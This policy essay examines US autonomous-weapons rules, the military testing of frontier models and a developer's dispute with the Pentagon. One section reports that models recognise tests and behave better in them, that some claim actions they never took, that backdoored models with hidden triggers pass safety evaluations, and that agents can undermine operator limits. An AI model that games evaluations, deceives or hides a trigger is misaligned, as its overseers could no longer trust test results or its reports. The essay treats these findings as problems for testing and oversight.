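Since 2012, the United States has had a policy on weapons that find their own targets. The policy does not prohibit developing or using such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, though news reports often describe it as a ban. Instead, top defence officials must approve some of these weapons, once before development and again before fielding. The current version of the policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 for short.

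### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels but not a general type of target. A drone boat is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against four landing ships he has watched leave port, but autonomous if he sends it to sink any landing ship it meets.

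The line can become unclear during an attack. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A convoy in the Taiwan Strait could likewise scatter among ferries and freighters.

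The classification also depends on how people intend to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drone, which Taiwan has bought, can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator still decides whether to attack. The drone counts as semi-autonomous largely because of that practice, and a force under pressure could change it quickly.

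Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to release the weapon, without anyone controlling it by hand or watching it afterwards. The flexible wording lets reviewers consider each case separately, but makes it hard to predict which weapon would fail the review.

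### Who signs, and what they must see

Three officials must approve each stage of a weapon that needs the senior review. Two of them take part in both.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
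| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Controls, training and doctrine have demonstrably allowed for it |
| Limits on the weapon | It should finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | Someone monitors changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Results of those tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
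| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Before development, the officials also check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. None of these checks requires a weapon that never fails, since the directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk and specifies that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. The signers therefore have to weigh the harm from failure against the benefit of use, much as in the earlier calculation.

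Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has publicised how quickly the department is adopting AI. At least one of the three signers therefore has a strong interest in speed, though the other two can refuse to sign.

### Exemptions

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review, although they still need ordinary testing and legal review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously.
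2. Weapons that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select equipment rather than people as targets.
3. Weapons that defend deployed drones, under the same two conditions.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, would probably fall under the second exemption, so the senior review would not cover it, even though Patriot mistakes killed three allied airmen in 2003. The same exemption probably covers many of the counter-drone systems in Hegseth's September memo, so the memo's deadlines are weak evidence of how fast a senior review could go.

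The directive also does not cover mines, unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapons, or "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion for cyberspace capabilities has no further conditions, so an agent that chose and disabled Chinese military networks by itself would not need the senior review, however much harm it could do.

A frontier model that recommends targets could be used without the senior review in two ways. If it only writes recommendations, the department can treat it as office software rather than a weapon system, and the directive doesn't apply. If engineers connect it to weapons, the combined system can still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition allows software to identify possible targets, point them out to operators and rank the ones they select, provided an operator decides which to engage. The definition sets no minimum time or evidence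 for that decision, so an officer could approve every ship on the approval-seeking model's list within seconds, and the department would need no senior signature. According to Just Security, it is also unclear how to classify agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

Some members of Congress have noticed this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. Guidelines would help, but they are weaker than requiring named officials to approve the system.

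The military may also come to rely less on operators' decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor, and says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. If forces used AI as the doctrine describes, more of their weapons would need the senior review.

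### The waiver

The directive lets any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official, for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the weapon needs neither set of approvals, and nobody has to make the checks that the signers would have made.

The directive does not define "urgent military need," require consultation with the other signers, or set a date by which a waiver expires. The term also covers only the harm from delay. A Deputy Secretary could therefore find that a commander urgently needs a weapon without considering whether it might sink a neutral ship, although a careful Deputy Secretary would consider that risk.

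The waiver covers only the senior review. Commanders must still follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, and the services must still design the weapon for appropriate human judgment, test it realistically, retest it after software changes and complete a legal review. But under a waiver, senior officials no longer have to verify that the services have done these things.

Most of the remaining duties are department policy rather than statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive them. Read literally, its authority covers even tests that the directive's own waiver does not. The board is not publicly known to have used this authority for an autonomous weapon.

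Congress has made waivers harder to hide. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a later version of it. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary can add a classified annex.

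Congress is notified of a waiver after it is granted and gets no veto. In a six-week battle over a landing, the committees might not learn of a waiver granted on the first day until less than two weeks remained. They would not be notified about a weapon that the department had classed as semi-autonomous, because it would not have needed a waiver. It is also unclear whether the law covers a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board, which has its own authority.

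Two other laws partly fill the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must report changes to the directive itself within 30 days and send Congress an annual report until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

### The public record

According to an account made public in 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review in the seven years since the directive first appeared. In November 2023, Bajak suggested in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a new Pentagon drone programme might force a decision on such weapons. If it did, the result has not been made public. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. In July, Just Security found no report of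 an offensive, fully autonomous weapon in American service, but also no official statement ruling one out. It named Project Whiplash, an effort to arm autonomous jet skis, as work that could eventually produce such a weapon.

The 2019 figure of zero reviews is hard to interpret. The military may have had no such weapons. Programme managers may also have kept a person choosing targets to avoid the review, in which case the requirement had an effect even though no review was held. More worryingly, officials may have stretched the semi-autonomous category to cover weapons that should have been reviewed. The annual reports should help the committees work out which explanation is right, but outsiders can't tell.

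### The overdue update

NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and annual reviews after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, treated the update as still to come. By early December, no new text had appeared in public. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. The defence committees should know which, because the law requires the department to notify them of changes to the directive. The 2023 version presumably remains in force until a new one replaces it.

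The order could lead to a stricter directive or a looser one. The White House wanted the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but also wanted the new text to fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that NSPM-11 has nothing like the framework of prohibited uses and minimum safeguards that came with the Biden-era memorandum. The directive's contents therefore matter more.

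Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require this, and the senior review exists for weapons that can attack without a human operator. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the last revision under President Biden, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that his team had written the directive to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. His trust is reasonable for a weapon that misses, because its users suffer the consequences, but less so for a weapon that hits the wrong ship, because others may bear most of the harm.

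### The Senate's proposals

Senators responded to NSPM-11 within days of Trump signing it on 5 June. Mark Kelly had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), a bill on human judgment in autonomous weapons, on 4 June. Adam Schiff followed on 8 June with the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which would set design and safety requirements. On 11 June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a Kelly amendment to its version of the annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the full bill because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

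The committee's bill would write the senior review into law. It would also set testing requirements and create a central place to report incidents, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would in effect rule out nuclear launches by AI, and would let the military use AI for other lethal attacks only with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

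NOTUS said the bill failed to explain what that judgment would look like. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists fairly specific requirements, such as operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how it selected targets. These requirements describe features of the machine but do not settle how long an operator must have, or what he must know, before he approves an attack.

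O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, wrote that the amendment would keep people in the kill chain and so effectively override the update Trump had ordered. This probably overstates the amendment's effect on the kill chain, because a law that copied the directive would also copy its permission for weapons that choose their own targets. The larger effect would be to make the review a statutory requirement, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. Hegseth could no longer drop the review by signing a new directive.

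The proposals had not become law by early December. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the chambers to settle the bill together with defence spending, so a dispute over money could delay the rules on weapons.

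If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, senators will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Adam Smith and Jack Reed to chair the two armed services committees. These changes probably make such rules more likely in 2027, although Trump could veto them.

### A swarm already at sea

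Suppose the US Navy has 200 armed drone boats east of Taiwan. An operator picks a flotilla, and the boats steer themselves to it. Jamming is getting worse, and engineers have written software that would let a boat that loses its link attack any landing ship inside a set area.

Under the directive's rules, which include a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review, the boats clearly need it. The directive covers them because they are armed and guided and are not mines. The new software makes them autonomous, because "any landing ship" is a type of target rather than a specific group. No exemption applies, since the boats attack rather than defend and nobody can supervise a boat without a link. The old version was semi-autonomous and never needed approval, so no earlier approval covers the new one. The Navy must get approval before it formally develops the change and again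 before it fields it.

In peacetime the boats would keep their old software while the Navy prepared its case for the new mode. The officials who had to sign the approval would ask about civilian ships. The recognition system in the earlier example was 95% accurate, yet half of the vessels it identified as troop carriers would be civilian. The officials might refuse, or approve the new mode only close to a landing beach, which most civilian traffic would have fled. Sea trials with ferries and jamming could easily take months.

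In war, the vice chairman could request and receive a waiver the same day. The Navy would still have to test the change, but the directive encourages simulation where feasible and requires only "appropriate" retesting. Engineers might run simulations overnight while lawyers did their review. Engineers would then have to send the update before the links failed. Boats that had already lost contact would keep the old software, so boats in the same swarm would behave differently, and commanders might not know which had the update. Congress might not be notified until after the landing had succeeded or failed.

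The Navy could also avoid asking for a waiver. An operator might designate every ship that left two Chinese ports that morning as one flotilla and let the boats choose which of them to attack. If the lawyers accepted that designation, the boats would still count as semi-autonomous, and the Navy would need no review, waiver or notice. A hurried staff may well prefer this, because no senior official has to take responsibility for it.

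The safest course would be to submit the new mode for review before a war. A later change needs a new review only if it makes the weapon so different that it falls outside what the officials approved, for instance in its targets, its surroundings or the countermeasures it faces. If the approval already covered lost communication links and several types of landing ship, engineers could make many wartime corrections without another review.

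### Quick and flexible, or only on paper

Defenders of the review can argue that the option of a waiver would help it survive a war. The directive doesn't forbid any weapon that a commander badly needs, so he has little reason to break the rules or ask Hegseth to abolish them. A stricter rule might be dropped within a week once ships were being sunk. A working group drawn from the main Pentagon offices can tell a programme early whether it needs a review and what problems to expect. Even a waiver leaves a record of what the department allowed and why, which is better than officers quietly changing software.

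Sceptics can reply that a rule is easy to keep if it seldom stops anything. There is no public example of the review rejecting or even approving a weapon. A single official can waive the review, and that official's superior has ordered the department to treat delay as a serious risk. Programmes can avoid the review by keeping an operator who approves whatever the software proposes, and the directive does not cover most of the likely uses of frontier models.

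The review would probably survive a Taiwan war formally, as its defenders argue, because waiving it is easier than abolishing it. But the sceptics seem closer to the truth in doubting that it would prevent much once the fighting began. The review is most useful in peacetime, when officials have time to refuse a weapon or narrow its use. Its value in war depends largely on how many weapons have gone through it by then. Congress could make that value easier to judge by publishing how many weapons have been reviewed, how long each review took and how many waivers the department has issued.

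## How militaries test models that do not give the same answer twice

Most uses of frontier models never reach the senior review, which itself relies on test results. The main check on these uses before fielding is ordinary test and evaluation, the military's procedures for finding out whether a system works and is safe to use. Those procedures suit machines that do one job in much the same way every time, but a frontier model does many jobs and is nondeterministic, meaning it can give different outputs to the same input.

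### The usual sequence

Testing a weapon starts with written requirements. A torpedo may have to run within a few feet of its set depth at a certain speed and range. In developmental testing, engineers measure the design against these figures under controlled conditions and fix what fails. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the weapon roughly as they would in war, often with other troops playing the enemy. The services' own test commands run most of these tests. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office that Congress created in 1983, oversees them for major American programmes and reports the results to Congress.

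The sequence depends on testers knowing in advance what to measure and on troops receiving the same weapon that was tested. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that nobody has specified what such a model is for or how much risk is acceptable, so testers have nothing definite to test it against. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. There is no agreed limit of this kind for a model that ranks ships.

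They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. Rejecting it seems too strict when a commander's only alternative is exhausted officers. But they are right that a model with the same error rate as people can still be riskier, since it can make the same mistake in many headquarters on the same day.

A model's answers can also change with the wording of a question. An officer who asks which ships are carrying troops may get a list that conflicts with the one a colleague gets by asking which ships are civilian. Testers therefore have to try many phrasings of each question as well as many situations. Results also vary greatly between tasks. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual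 questions. The benchmark is designed to provoke invented answers, so these figures do not predict errors in staff work, but they show that a single overall score would mean little.

In a war, the enemy also chooses some of the model's inputs. Chinese forces could repaint ships, send false radio traffic or plant misleading text in documents they expect an American model to read. Testers can include the tricks they think of, but Chinese officers could invent new ones after the tests are done.

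### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers do not know p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds for small failure rates, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would then need about 4,700 trials in total to support the claim of 1 in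 1,000.

A model that tests well can still fail many times when it is heavily used. At 100,000 uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials with no failures cannot show that. In NSPM-11, the White House defined reliability as performing "without failure", which no number of trials can prove.

A small test can be enough to support a modest claim. If a model makes 2 errors in 100 trials, the upper bound on its error rate is about 6%. That is good evidence that it performs better than officers who err 10% of the time, provided its errors do about as much harm as theirs. A force in a hurry could reasonably rely on such evidence to field a model that sorts supply requests, but it would need a far larger test before letting a model nominate targets.

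### Similar cases and new versions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, and test cases often are not. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and phrase each in 30 ways, which gives 3,000 trials. If all the phrasings of a scenario succeed or fail together, the testers have really run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the results within each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the standard formula gives

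3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194

effective trials and a bound of about 1.5%. Running an identical question many times helps even less with new situations, although it does show how much the answers vary.

The trials must also resemble actual use. If only 1% of the 3,000 cases involve jamming, the testers have seen the model pass just 30 cases with jamming, and its failure rate under jamming could still be as high as 10%. In a war in the strait, most cases might involve jamming.

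Updating a model also weakens the evidence, because a change meant to improve one skill can alter other behaviour. Testers can repeat the old cases, but they are less useful if they were in the new model's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to avoid that problem by keeping its test data secret. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency's new platform grades models in selected areas on exclusive data.

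Repeating a test also takes staff time. If an officer needs five minutes to mark each answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Hegseth's strategy allows only 30 days from a model's public release. Ten officers could finish the marking in just over three days, so a serious test of one task could fit within the deadline. But a general-purpose model does hundreds of tasks, and officers who know enough about Chinese shipping to mark the answers would have other work in a crisis.

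A War on the Rocks article calls the traditional approach to testing "test now, deploy forever" and considers it obsolete for models that keep changing. It also warns that rushing an evaluation can defeat its purpose, because operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. Some will, but others may trust it too much, and the article acknowledges that fluent, precise recommendations encourage this.

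### Guidance, and who is left to apply it

A Defense Department manual from December 2024 covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the department's chief AI office published a toolkit for generative AI around the same time. In one of the office's own evaluations, which it described in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tried three language models on medical tasks and reported over 800 possible weaknesses. Developers can use such a list to find what to repair, but it does not give a failure rate, and it is little evidence of how the same models would perform in a naval battle.

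The Pentagon's AI oversight office has had trouble staffing its safety work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), GAO found that only three of the ten posts in the office's Responsible AI Division were filled in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to share good practice between the department's branches did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four branches told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

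The restructuring has also made it harder for outsiders to see who is in charge. The chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered in September that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" in official language. The new name does not mark a technical advance. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's website now names only two leaders, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the programme for the Maven targeting software. A headquarters that finds a dangerous fault in Maven needs to know who that is so it can report the fault.

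### The cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones, according to DefenseScoop. Sources give different figures for the office's original size because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 positions, perhaps because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. Hegseth cut the civilian workforce by between 63% and 76%, depending on which starting figure is used. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions.

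The office's workload fell by less than its staffing. Its oversight list went from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for years. The office had about 2.1 programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and about 3.8 after the partial recovery. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee weapons in fields they did not know well. A halt to a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

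Two changes are directly relevant to AI. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track buying route. Staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. However, the office's cyber unit was back to nine posts, one fewer than before the cuts, and its expertise would be useful for testing agents that work in computer networks.

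Hegseth defended the cuts as a way to remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. He has also said he wants to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is coherent if new weapons arrive sooner and mostly work. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The office concentrates on major weapon programmes, so even at full strength it probably would not have tested a chatbot for staff work. The cuts matter more for models inside weapons and command systems.

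Outsiders will find it harder to judge the effects, because the office took its reports off its public website in 2026. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable for detailed test results, but it is a weaker reason for removing every report, including ones that had been public for years and that China has presumably copied.

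### What NSPM-11 has produced

The June memorandum required officials to write a plan for computing resources, including an AI test range for national security, by 3 September 2026. Testers could use such a range to run a model on simulated military networks against people playing Chinese hackers. But the White House made the range conditional on funding. The Defense Department was to submit the standard test methods through the National Security Agency (NSA) by 3 October.

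By early December neither the plan nor the methods had appeared in public. The officials may have met both deadlines in secret, since the memorandum allows for classified methods and requires publication only "where appropriate". The lack of publication is therefore not evidence that they failed, but it does mean that allies and outside experts cannot check the methods.

Some related work is public. In October, NIST, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). They cover incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and undermine the limits operators set. The practices are useful for stopping an agent, but a commander could not learn from them how often a model misreads a ship. The NSA also has a key role in a voluntary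 government programme for testing companies' models, but its deputy director did not disclose which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it believes supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. As with the 3/n rule, the practical conclusion is that a force should expect to find new faults after it fields a model, and should plan for them.

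### Models that recognise a test

All the calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption can fail when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. CNAS reports that on some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, also from 2025, did so less than 10% of the time. Training with more reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks, appears to increase this awareness greatly, so models released in 2026 may well recognise tests at least as often as Sonnet 4.5.

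Recognising a test does no harm if the model would have behaved well anyway. Anthropic's researchers therefore inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than the 80% figure because it suggests that awareness was preventing some misbehaviour. Inhibiting parts of a model might also affect it in other ways, so the experiment does not show exactly how much of the good behaviour was due to awareness.

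A test can become much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the cases in a 3,000-case test and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other 600 cases provide information about its behaviour in ordinary use. If it has no failures in those 600 either, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/600, or 1 in 200, instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every case, a perfect score provides no information about its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers may also underestimate the share of cases a model recognises, since it could recognise a test without writing that down.

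Military tests may be easy for a model to recognise, because exercises use invented ship names, tidy data and crises that always happen on schedule. A model might also mistake genuine reports of a war over Taiwan for an exercise, because the war would resemble thousands of published war games. It could then behave better than usual, as it does in tests, or it could recommend attacks that it would avoid if it took the consequences to be real. The published rates do not show which is more likely.

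Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested by replaying real traffic from earlier operations. OpenAI similarly tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and still found some knowing deception, such as the model claiming to have done things it had not done. Realistic inputs can therefore reveal faults, but testers can't tell from the results how many stayed hidden.

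Testers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because models sometimes state there that they intend to deceive. But CNAS warns that if government buyers reject models for such statements, developers may train the models to stop writing them while the behaviour continues. A sensible buyer would investigate a suspicious passage rather than simply require that none appear.

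A hidden trigger is even harder to find. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and these models passed standard safety evaluations. If the cue appears only in war, even a million peacetime trials may miss it. CNAS therefore wants buyers of models for high-stakes uses to test their outputs and also learn what happened during training. Most of that information is available only from the developer.

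### What a shortened wartime test could keep

Suppose war has begun, and a headquarters in Hawaii wants a new model to summarise reports of shipping near Taiwan. The headquarters cannot wait for a full evaluation, but it could still run several parts of one.

The headquarters could approve the model for summaries alone and test only that. Testers would then have a definite job to measure, and a few hundred cases would expose the common errors but not the rare ones. The limit works only while officers respect it, and under pressure someone will ask the model which ships to attack. Software that denies the model access to targeting systems is a better barrier than an instruction, although an officer can still copy a summary into a target list by hand.

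A staged release gives a model to a small share of users first, so that visible faults are caught after few failures. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses and forces use it 100,000 times a day, a full release would cause about 100 failures on the first day, while a release to 1% of users would cause about one. Over three days, that small group would have a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once, by the 3/n rule. A staged release misses faults that users cannot see, and those that arise only when many headquarters rely on the same model or when the enemy has learned to deceive it.

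In **shadow running**, the new model works on live reports while staff carry on as usual, and nobody acts on its output until someone has compared it with theirs. Real inputs make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. If a headquarters handles 500 reports a day, a two-week trial covers 7,000, and finding no errors implies, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 2,300. If reviewers notice only half the errors, that limit doubles. Shadow running can catch omissions that a user reading only the model's summary would miss, but not mistakes that the staff also make. It also requires extra people, and spending two weeks of a six-week battle on the trial might lose the force a third of the model's benefit.

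Shadow running is harder for an agent in an enemy network, because the network reacts to what the agent does. The agent can propose each step to a human operator, who compares it with his own plan. This comparison catches reckless steps, but it does not show how the agent would act if it ran alone for several hours.

Logs let engineers find out what went wrong after a failure, though they don't prevent one. This was difficult with the Patriot batteries in 1991 because they carried no data recorders. Logs are even more important for nondeterministic models. Participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident because the system can behave differently the next time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The log therefore needs to include the exact input, the model version, the data and tools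 the model used, and the output. It will still miss anything that engineers didn't think to record, and people may not have time to read it during a war.

The headquarters should keep the old system running, along with people who still know how to use it, so that it can drop a bad model within minutes instead of waiting for a repair. Agents are harder to withdraw because they can hold passwords and have access to several connected services. Disconnecting one computer may not stop them, so operators also have to revoke their credentials. Someone has to notice the fault before the headquarters can switch back, and switching back cannot recall a missile or restore a Chinese warning network that an agent has already disabled.

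## Whether a developer can limit or withdraw a model in wartime

A headquarters can switch off a model it no longer trusts. The model's developer may also want to restrict or withdraw it, and often knows more about its faults than military testers do. Developers can therefore slow early fielding by refusing to let forces use a model for tasks it isn't ready for. But most of their controls weaken once the model runs on a military network, and since early 2026 the US government has been trying to remove much of the control they have left.

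### What a developer controls

The most visible control is the usage policy, a list of things that customers agree not to do with a model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude, describes how such a policy works on military systems. By January 2026, the policy for the Defense Department's platform suppliers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude. If it learned of a breach at all, it would probably have been from the press or a whistleblower.

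If a military breaches a limit written into its contract, the developer can sue or stop supplying new versions. Neither would help much in a battle lasting six weeks, and a judge is unlikely to order a headquarters to stop using a model during the fighting.

Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so they work without legal action or a network connection. But they are crude, because they depend mostly on how a request is worded. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. The conservative site PJ Media reports, in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), that Claude also refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence. A model can also fail to refuse when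 it should. One that would decline to choose a target may still rank ships by how likely they are to carry troops if the request doesn't mention that the list goes to a drone boat.

Developers can also monitor how their models are used. Anthropic's commercial safeguards detect some harmful activity as it happens and can intervene. On Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, the safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

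Staff with security clearances could fill part of that gap by working beside the users, as the contractors' engineers did on JSTARS. They can explain a model's weaknesses and may notice when officers start using it for something new. But they have no veto, and the department can send them home. A company that waited until a war broke out to seek clearances might well be too late, since Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects.

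The last control is over updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or shut it down in minutes. On a classified network, the developer may have no access to the model, as was the case with Claude. It can still refuse to supply the next version, which would put real pressure on a force in a year-long blockade. In a short war, the force would keep using the version it had.

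### The Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

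Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

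Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". In a war over Taiwan, courts would probably show the department similar deference in cases brought by other developers.

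The two courts eventually reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under the law in her case, which defines one as an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. The department had first argued that Anthropic might use a back door into its deployed models, but no longer disputed that the company had none. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

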